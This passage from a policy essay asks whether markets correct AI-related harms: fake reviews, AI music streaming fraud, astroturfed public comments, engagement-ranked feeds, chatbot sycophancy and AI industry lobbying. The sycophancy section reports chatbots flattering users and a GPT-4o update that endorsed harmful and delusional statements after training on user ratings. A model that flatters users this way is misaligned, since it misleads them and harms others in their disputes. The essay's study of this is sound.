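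Amazon earns a commission when a fake review leads to a sale, but loses business if shoppers stop trusting reviews. It deleted about half of the reviews of the products in the study, but only after an average delay of more than 100 days, by which time the seller had already made the extra sales. Facebook, which hosted the groups, had less reason to act because the disappointed shoppers were Amazon's customers.

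Music streaming has different losers. Fraudsters upload songs and use automated accounts to play them and collect royalties. Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, but in 2025 up to 85 per cent of their streams were fraudulent. Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations.

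Together, those figures imply that fraudulent plays of AI music make up at most about 2.6 per cent of streams. Streaming services typically pay royalties from a shared pool, so if these plays earned their full share of a $100 million pool, they would take up to $2.6 million from other musicians, while the service would still pay out $100 million. A single musician might lose a few dollars and never notice. But record companies hold the rights to thousands of musicians' work, can audit their payments, and could withdraw music that the service needs. Deezer may also want to please listeners who dislike AI music. It has organised suppliers and paying customers to worry about, and it labelled the tracks without a law requiring it to.

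A government agency is also an intermediary, and how much it wants to find fakes can depend on which side the fakes support. The broadband industry expected the FCC's chairman to welcome its comments as political cover. At the California air district, the staff who checked the emails had spent nearly two years working on the rules those emails attacked. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that agencies should not decide for themselves when to check for fakes.

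### What happens if officials ignore mass comments?

Astroturfing would do little harm if officials ignored the number of comments, and some evidence suggests they do. An analysis described in E&E News' *Inside the oil industry’s efforts to sway regulatory comment periods* found little consistency between mass comment campaigns and the rules that agencies later adopted. But the political scientist Steven Balla explains in the same article that comments can still help an agency that has already made up its mind. In his example, the Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama could tell a Republican Senate that the vast majority of comments supported its plan. Volume may matter more in local politics, because an elected board can vote however it likes, whereas US federal agencies must respond to relevant arguments.

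Discounting the comments also hurts the people who wrote real ones. Suppose 1,000 residents write in favour of a rule and 1,000 against, and a campaign adds 9,000 fake messages against it. The official sees a majority of ten to one against the rule. If she gives every message a tenth of its usual weight, the majority still looks like ten to one, though it counts for less beside her other evidence, and the 2,000 real writers lose nine-tenths of their influence. If she demands proof of identity instead, the fakes disappear, but perhaps only 300 supporters and 600 opponents provide it, and an even split looks like two to one against.

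If commenting became harder, companies with paid lobbyists would cope better than residents who have no other way to be heard. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* notes that online comments opened consultations to carers, shift workers and people with disabilities. These people would presumably be among the first to give up. Simple checks, such as asking for a postcode, discourage fewer people, but a fraudster with a stolen list of addresses would pass them.

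Suspicion of astroturfing can also discredit real opposition. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT accounts linked to China had written social media posts about data centres raising Americans' electricity bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026). The accounts may well have been fake, but some households, including in Ohio, do face higher bills partly because of data centres. OpenAI needs data centres, so it gains if officials come to see the complaints as foreign propaganda.

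A California law signed on 30 September forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a person contacted a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI to help write their own comments, as long as they send no more than a person ordinarily would.

The law would not cover a company that copied names into a database with ordinary software, as the lead generators did in 2017, and CiviClick would presumably repeat that it had used no AI. Agencies may use the detection tools that large AI developers must provide, but *SB 1159* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes those tools as covering audio, images and video, so they could expose a fake witness on a video call but not necessarily a fake email. Two civil-liberties groups opposed the bill because officials might mistake a real person for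 a machine, or question commenters to find out, even though California lets people speak at local meetings under an alias.

The bill's passage is some evidence that scattered victims of astroturfing can get help. An early version passed the state Senate by 38 votes to none. The victims had organised allies, since cities, counties and the Bay Area air district supported the bill, partly because mass comments waste their staff's time. The companies that pay for such campaigns registered no opposition, which would have been awkward for them to explain. But legislators acted only after reporters had exposed particular campaigns, and they could do nothing about campaigns that nobody noticed.

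### The six tests

| Test | Result for fake public comments |
|---|---|
| 1. Customer share | Near zero: the sponsor is the customer, and gets the comments it paid for |
| 2. Notice and trace | Rarely, and usually because an official or reporter asks |
| 3. Customer response | No sign that sponsors leave; one praised his supplier in public |
| 4. Voluntary fix | Little by suppliers; OpenAI looks for some covert campaigns |
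| 5. Legal price | Not yet testable |
| 6. Harm per use | Unknown |

The results for astroturfing fit the hypothesis better than those for cloned voices, because most victims of a voice scam at least know that they have lost money. Reviews and music do better on the first and fourth tests, because shoppers and record companies do business with the firms that can remove the fakes.

For the fifth test, California could be compared with other states if somebody measures fake comments before and after its new law takes effect. Counting complaints wouldn't be enough, because people complain only if they discover that a campaign used their names. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out AI-generated comments, but these could also flag comments from real people who asked a chatbot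 for help. A better method would be to ask randomly chosen senders in every large consultation, by post and telephone as well as email, whether they submitted the comments. With 400 answers from a representative sample, rather than the five the California air district had, an agency would know the share of fakes to within about 5 percentage points.

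## Does user choice correct manipulative feeds and flattering chatbots?

Someone who thinks a social media feed wastes her time or a chatbot flatters her can stop using it today. She knows which product is responsible, and leaving costs no money. So if markets correct harms to customers, they should correct these.

User choice may not correct these products, for three reasons. People often use a product more than they want to, because stopping now is harder than planning to stop tomorrow. Leaving can also cut them off from friends who stay. And most feeds are free and funded by advertisers, so dissatisfied users can't demand a lower price, and the company earns more the longer they keep looking. The second and third reasons apply less to chatbots, which people mostly use alone and often pay for. The main difficulty with chatbots is that users seem to like being flattered.

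### How engagement ranking works

*Engagement ranking* means ordering a feed by predicted clicks, replies and viewing time. X (formerly Twitter) publishes code for its main feed, so outsiders can see how it works. According to X, the system first collects candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform, then filters some out. A model predicts how likely the user is to respond to each remaining post in various ways. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists 15 responses, including liking the post, replying, lingering on it, and blocking or reporting its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score.

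The weights largely determine which posts rank highest. In code that Twitter released in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts and a like counted as half a repost, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. A political insult with a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. The insult appears well above the photo, even if the most likely reply is an angry one.

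Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether people want what such a system selects. In February 2023, for each of 806 American Twitter users, they collected the top ten posts from the user's ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every post. Researchers usually report differences in answers between such sets in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is small.

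The posts chosen by engagement ranking expressed more anger than those in a chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24). Users preferred the chronological feed's political posts to the ranked ones by 0.18 standard deviations, but they slightly preferred the ranked posts across all subjects, by 0.06.

A competitor that gave users what they asked for might not remove much of the hostility either. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the posts each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but almost all of the hostility it removed was directed at the user's own side.

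### How much of the time is unwanted?

People may be content with each post and still regret the evening they spent scrolling. In a 2020 experiment described in *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tracked how long about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They looked for the two components of addiction as economists define it, which are habit formation (using a product today increases use later) and self-control problems (people plan to cut down and then fail to).

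To test for habit formation, Allcott and colleagues paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool that blocked an app once they reached a daily limit they had set themselves. Limits were optional, but 89 per cent of this group set one, and use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests they found it hard to limit their use without it.

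Allcott and colleagues use these results and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and short videos have become much more common since 2020, so the figure today could be quite different.

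A platform could in principle sell its own users a tool to limit their use. The tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 7.7 hours over three weeks, so a platform that earned less than about 55 cents in advertising per hour of use would gain by selling it for $4.20. But the participants' limits covered several companies' apps, and a platform that sold protection from its own feed would be admitting that people have trouble leaving it. If its advertising income were proportional to viewing time, removing all of the unwanted use for free would cut that income by 31 per cent.

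The harm to users may still be modest. Participants who were paid to cut down reported slightly better well-being, by 0.09 SD, and the effect of the time limits was too small to distinguish from zero. About 42 per cent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, so people can use a platform too much and still be far better off with it than without it.

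### Why do students stay on apps they would pay to switch off?

Estimates of what a platform is worth to its users usually assume that everyone else's use stays the same. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) show how much this assumption can matter in *Product market traps in social media*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw a random amount and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept.

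| Who switches off for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The student, after hearing that the other participants will get offers to switch off too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participants on campus, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

A student whose answers match the TikTok averages is $24 worse off over four weeks when everyone on her campus, including her, uses TikTok than when nobody does. If she alone quits, she loses another $55, so she stays. If 1,000 students are in her position, they all stay, and together they are $24,000 worse off every four weeks than if TikTok were switched off.

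This is a collective-action problem like the ones Olson described. A student who quits TikTok makes it slightly less necessary for everyone else, but she alone bears the disadvantages of quitting. Having some of her friends quit first would not be enough, since students still wanted $39 to quit when they expected other people to leave. A rival with a better feed would face the same obstacle, because the first students to switch would miss what their friends still posted on TikTok.

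Users who wished they could switch a platform off for everyone most often said they stayed on it for fear of missing out. This was the main reason for 76 per cent of such Instagram users and 40 per cent of such TikTok users. Part of the harm falls on people who don't use the platform, since 83 per cent of students who weren't on TikTok would pay something to have it switched off on campus. Only 5 per cent of students said they would prefer a world without a maps app, which the researchers included for comparison.

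Estimates of how many people are in the trap depend on the question asked. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay for a four-week switch-off on campus, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Perhaps many of them would enjoy a month's break and then want TikTok back. For Instagram, the figures were 46 and 57 per cent. College students live unusually close to the people they follow, so the trap may be weaker for a 50-year-old whose friends are scattered across the country.

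*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the same economists' full paper on the experiment, concludes that both platforms have a positive value to consumers by the standard measure, but a negative value once the effects on nonusers are included. This weakens the argument that feeds must be worth hundreds of billions of dollars because people demand so much money to give them up, since the $55 partly measures how unpleasant it is to be the only one who has left.

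But people who leave on their own don't seem to suffer much. In an earlier experiment, Allcott and colleagues report, a four-week break from Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, even though other people stayed. Either people overestimate what they will miss, or the well-being surveys don't measure something they value.

### What happens when researchers change the feed?

If engagement ranking does serious damage, a different ranking should help, and recent experiments have tested this on real feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American users in 2023 to X's ranked or chronological feed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down. *The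 Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also used a browser extension, to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. One added news from trustworthy sources, and another promoted constructive posts over insulting ones.

| Experiment | Users and length | Feelings about the other party | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 for seven weeks | No significant change | Up 0.14 SD with the ranked feed switched on |
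| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 for one week | 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 for up to six months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Facebook down 0.37 minutes a day, Reddit down 0.2, X up 0.32 |

The political effects are real but small. Stray and colleagues note that a 1.5-degree change would reverse about two and a half years of growing hostility in the United States, and that a platform could apply it to everyone indefinitely. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on well-being. These experiments could not test what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and people began to write different posts in response. Still, the results give little support to the strongest claims about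 what ranking does to the average adult.

Small changes in use can matter to a company. For someone who spends half an hour a day on Facebook, a loss of 0.37 minutes, or 22 seconds, is 1.2 per cent of the total. If Meta lost the same share of its revenue, it would lose more than $2 billion a year. X is more encouraging, because most of the alternative rankings there seemed to increase use.

Users would not necessarily reward a platform for improving its feed. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people with the altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The ranking that added news reduced hostility between the parties but was among the least pleasant to use. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they could hardly have chosen a platform for its better ranking.

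Letting users switch the ranking off may also come too late to undo its effect on their views. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who moved from X's chronological feed to its ranked one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policy and current events. Those who moved the other way did not change back, probably because the ranked feed had introduced them to conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left it. About three-quarters of the participants were using the ranked feed, X's default, when the experiment began.

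### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases.

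The Decoder describes one case from the study, in which someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a chatbot that took their side, and the others got a more critical one. Afterwards, those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

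In a further experiment, participants who knew that the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but the flattery influenced both groups equally. Participants often called the flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair", and users who believe this have no reason to look for another adviser.

The experiment with real quarrels can't show how much of the difference was harmful, because nobody heard the other side. Some participants may have been in the right, and the critical chatbot may have persuaded them otherwise. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The experiments with invented quarrels avoid the first problem, because people on Reddit had already judged the user to be in the wrong. These experiments also found larger effects. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read critical advice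 apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattering advice.

The other person in the quarrel is a third party who may never learn that a chatbot was involved. A friend who doesn't get an apology will blame the user and so have no reason to complain to the chatbot's maker.

### Does competition make chatbots flatter more or less?

OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o without a court or regulator ordering it to. The version, released on 25 April 2025, endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Users noticed almost at once, and by 29 April OpenAI had restored an earlier version after what VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) called "widespread reports" of excessive flattery.

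Ordinary commercial feedback made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on such short-term signals. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In a second statement, quoted by Willison (2025), it said that problems with a model's personality should in future be enough to stop a launch.

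The market produced the flattery and then helped to remove it. Users' ratings rewarded individual agreeable answers until the chatbot's flattery became so obvious that it embarrassed the company. This kind of correction works best on crude flattery, because a chatbot that calmly takes the user's side in a quarrel is much less likely to make the news.

Some customers also wanted GPT-4o's warmth back. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company made it available again to paying customers. This version was less flattering than the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and some users preferred it for reasons unrelated to flattery. But the protest showed OpenAI that customers would object to losing a chatbot whose manner they liked.

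Even a slight preference for flattery could matter to a company. If two chatbots start with the same number of users, and the flattering one keeps 96 per cent of them each month while the blunter one keeps 95 per cent, the flattering one will have 13 per cent more of its original users left after a year. But Cheng and colleagues measured only people's stated intentions, immediately after a single conversation. Some users may leave a flattering chatbot after losing a friend because of its advice, if they see the connection.

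Competition should correct flattery better when customers soon learn the truth. A programmer who asks whether her code is ready to release will find out if the chatbot was too kind, and a company buying AI for its engineers has good reason to prefer a critical one. Experts who catch hallucinations help protect the model's other users, who don't want false citations either. Demand for critical code review is less likely to protect other users from flattery, because many people like to hear that they were right, and developers can give a model one manner for reviewing code and another for discussing a marriage.

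A company's incentive to keep users talking to its chatbot also depends on how the chatbot earns money. A subscriber pays the same each month however long she talks, and the company pays for the computing power behind every answer, so it needs her to renew but gains nothing from an extra hour of conversation. If the chatbot were funded by advertising, the company would gain both from keeping her as a user and from the extra hour.

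### How feeds and chatbots do on the six tests

| Test | Feeds | Flattering chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer share | High if users count as customers, though nonusers lose too | High, though the other person in a quarrel may lose as well |
| 2. Notice and trace | Users notice the lost time, but rarely the ranking | Only when the flattery is obvious |
| 3. Customer response | Some would pay for time limits, but few want to leave alone | Users prefer the flattering version |
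| 4. Voluntary fix | Partial: X offered a chronological feed | Yes, for the April 2025 update |
| 5. Legal price | Not yet testable | The April 2025 update went without a legal order |
| 6. Harm per use | Unknown | Unknown for current models |

Both products do well on the first test and badly on the third. Most of their victims are customers, yet they put little pressure on the companies, which complicates the simple division between customers and strangers. The students who would pay to be rid of TikTok still open it every day, so its usage figures look the same as they would if those students loved it.

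In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable for designing addictive platforms, so it may soon be possible to test whether legal liability changes how feeds are designed. If Meta and Google now change features they had defended for years, starting where lawsuits are most likely to succeed, user choice was probably not enough to make them change.

For chatbots, the sixth test needs newer data. Cheng and colleagues examined models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, so their results may not apply to current chatbots. Researchers could give the same 2,000 Reddit posts to each new model, but the posts are public, so developers could train a model to do well on them. A test that is harder to game would use new quarrels and give the chatbot each person's account in a separate conversation. If the chatbot tells each person that the other should apologise, it is flattering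 at least one of them.

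## Do the firms that profit shape the rules on AI?

AI companies have far more at stake in any one rule than each of the scattered people it would protect, so the theory of concentrated interests predicts that the companies will usually win. They are spending heavily on politics, but they have spent some of that money fighting each other, and in 2025 and 2026 their side lost several of the most public contests. The companies did better at winning amendments, delays and vetoes, which few voters follow.

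### How much do AI companies spend on lobbying?

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts total lobbying spending by 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations at $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, up 10 per cent on a year earlier. Six of the companies paid for 324 lobbyists, or about three for every five members of Congress.

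Specialist AI companies are increasing their lobbying spending faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The exact amount is uncertain. For the previous quarter, Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million, while POGO's imply about $6.1 million, possibly because the two groups count payments to outside lobbying firms differently.

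*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company. At its 2025 revenue, Meta earns that much in about 15 minutes. A company needs to spend very little when no organised group opposes it, so the small sum doesn't mean that Meta cares little about regulation. For the same reason, the recent rise in lobbying may be a sign that the companies' opponents are getting stronger. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that companies are spending so much because Americans are demanding regulation.

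Steinhauser also said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is no longer true. Anthropic's lobbying covers AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Federal disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on but not whether it wanted stricter or weaker rules, so lobbying totals combine money from opposing sides.

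### How do companies influence policy?

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed AI policy experts about how companies try to influence American rules. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, plus one current and one former congressional staffer.

| Channel | Interviews that named it as important | Example |
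|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would let China win an "AI arms race" |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories or lending them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Claiming that only people who build AI understand it |
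| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money |

Companies can use voluntary codes to set the agenda. Several experts worried that the safety policies companies publish become the starting point for any law. Meta's help in drafting Hong Kong's voluntary charter on scams had a similar effect, since the final text contained only what Meta had already promised.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more that companies would get weak rules or none than that large developers would use strict rules to keep out competitors. Only three interviews covered the second possibility. The experts named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. This range of goals makes capture hard to prove, because an accuser first has to say what policy would have served the public.

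The counts show which channels experts had noticed, not how much each one changes policy. Wei and colleagues recruited their experts partly through referrals and convenience sampling, left out anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and showed each expert a list of channels before asking which mattered. The interviews also took place before most of the election spending, so the low figure for donations is out of date.

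In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, most often attempts to shape public debate or get around existing law. They want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. But a count of attempts can't show how many worked, or whether the public would have been better off if those had failed.

### What did $79 million buy in the midterms?

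Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Much of the money came from two networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also one of its largest donors. Olson expected small groups with a lot at stake to behave this way.

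The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money isn't used for elections.

The amounts in the table for the last four races come from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

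| Race | Money from AI committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
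| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

Bores had co-written New York's law on advanced AI, and the two networks put about two-fifths of their combined primary spending into his race. He lost, as Leading the Future wanted, although its side had spent less. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry gained little in policy.

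The losses in November are weaker evidence about the effect of AI money than they seem. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the candidates AI committees backed in close races were Republicans. Those candidates might have lost that year regardless of who paid for their advertisements. South Carolina is better evidence of a backlash, because the winner, Annie Andrews, had made an issue of AI by calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

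High win rates can mislead too. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI committees copied, backs many candidates who are already certain to win. In 2026, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. By late October, the AI committees had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

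Election results also don't show whether the spending makes legislators afraid to sponsor AI bills. A state legislator who saw a committee spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor one, and nobody would count this as a win for the industry. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how many AI bills legislators introduced before and after the committees spent money in their states.

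### Who is winning the fight over state AI laws?

Congress has passed few rules on AI, so most American rules come from the states. Companies complain, with some justice, that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for small firms. They also have a strategic reason to want one national law, which can override, or *preempt*, all the state laws at once. Suppose an industry has a 90 per cent chance of defeating a bill in any one state. If all fifty states consider such a bill, the industry's chance of defeating every one is only about 0.5 per cent. If companies then find it cheaper to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere than to sell different products in different states, losing in one state costs them almost as much as a national law would.

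| Date | Attempt to limit state AI laws | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A moratorium in the federal budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband money from them | No court ruling on state AI laws |
| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A recommendation to Congress |
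| July 2026 | A proposed FTC statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | The FTC asked for public comments |
| June to November 2026 | A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act | Its sponsors are revising it to protect stronger state laws |

The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a five-year version with Ted Cruz, its main supporter, then withdrew from the deal and proposed removing the moratorium altogether. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, but that margin overstates the opposition. The result had been in doubt only days earlier, and Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew he had lost.

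The moratorium was defeated, which counts against a simple prediction that the industry wins, but the groups that opposed it were well organised. State attorneys general and governors wanted to keep their powers, child-safety groups had their own staff and supporters, and musicians wanted to protect a Tennessee law against copying people's voices. Someone who had lost money to a scam that used a cloned voice benefited from these groups' work without having to join them.

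Since then, the federal government has tried to achieve by executive action what Congress refused to enact. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

A lawsuit can put pressure on a state even if no court decides it. In 2024, Colorado passed a law to protect people from discrimination when AI helps decide matters such as loans and jobs. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to give notices. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The outcome fits the theory well, because people rarely know when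 a faulty system has turned them down. A notice would at least tell a rejected borrower that AI was involved, though not whether the system was wrong. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado had already postponed the original law and some of its own officials had doubted that it would work.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the first draft of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill as introduced is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate companies that deploy AI.

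Most state rules on the harms studied here would probably survive the bill, but some rules on voice-cloning services might not, because these services often build their own models as well as selling them to the public. If a court treated such a service as a developer, a state might be unable to make it pay for an outside audit of its consent checks. In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed leaving states free to pass laws stronger than the federal one. The audit requirement could then stand, although somebody would have to decide which law is stronger. The question passes to a new House with a Democratic majority in January.

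### What happened to rules on particular harms?

| Proposal | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, 2024 | Voice cloning | Passed unanimously |
| California's AB 1064, 2025 | Companion chatbots that manipulate or flatter children | Vetoed |
| California's SB 243, 2025 | Companion chatbots | Signed after amendments |
| Kids Online Safety Act (federal) | Manipulative feeds | Passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024, but the House never voted on that version |
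| EU AI Liability Directive | Harms that victims can't trace | Withdrawn in 2025 |

The ELVIS Act lets people sue over unauthorised copies of their voices. It also covers companies whose software is mainly for making such copies. The law protects everybody in Tennessee, but the state's music industry campaigned for it, so an organised industry was on the same side as the scattered victims. The voice-cloning companies were young and small by comparison.

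AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harming them, for example by putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. This would have been close to a ban on sycophancy towards children. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might stop children from using chatbots at all. He did sign SB 243, which requires safeguards against suicide and lets injured people sue. Legislators had removed a provision from an earlier draft of SB 243 that would have stopped chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged. The industry avoided the rules that most directly threatened engagement but took on a new risk of lawsuits.

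Issue One alleges that in 2026 Meta tried to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act giving the industry immunity from claims about children's safety and privacy. Issue One campaigns against the political influence of technology companies, so its account is one side of the story, but a company that had just lost in front of a jury would have reason to ask for such a clause. If the Act passed with the clause in it, voters who hadn't read the clause would think the Act was a win for children.

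The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people prove who was responsible for a harm. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the damage. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Technology companies had opposed the directive, and an expert in Wei and colleagues' study noted that 77 per cent of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Several governments also doubted that the directive was necessary, since the EU had just updated its law on defective products to include software. That law covers injury and damaged property, but would not help a pensioner who sent his savings to a fraudster. The withdrawal fits the theory, but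 does not prove regulatory capture.

In these cases, the industry did worst in public votes on simple questions. It did better when the decision depended on details or on whether a bill got a vote. The cases are not a random sample, and they leave out bills that no legislator dared to introduce.

### Could companies want strict rules, and do officials need their help?

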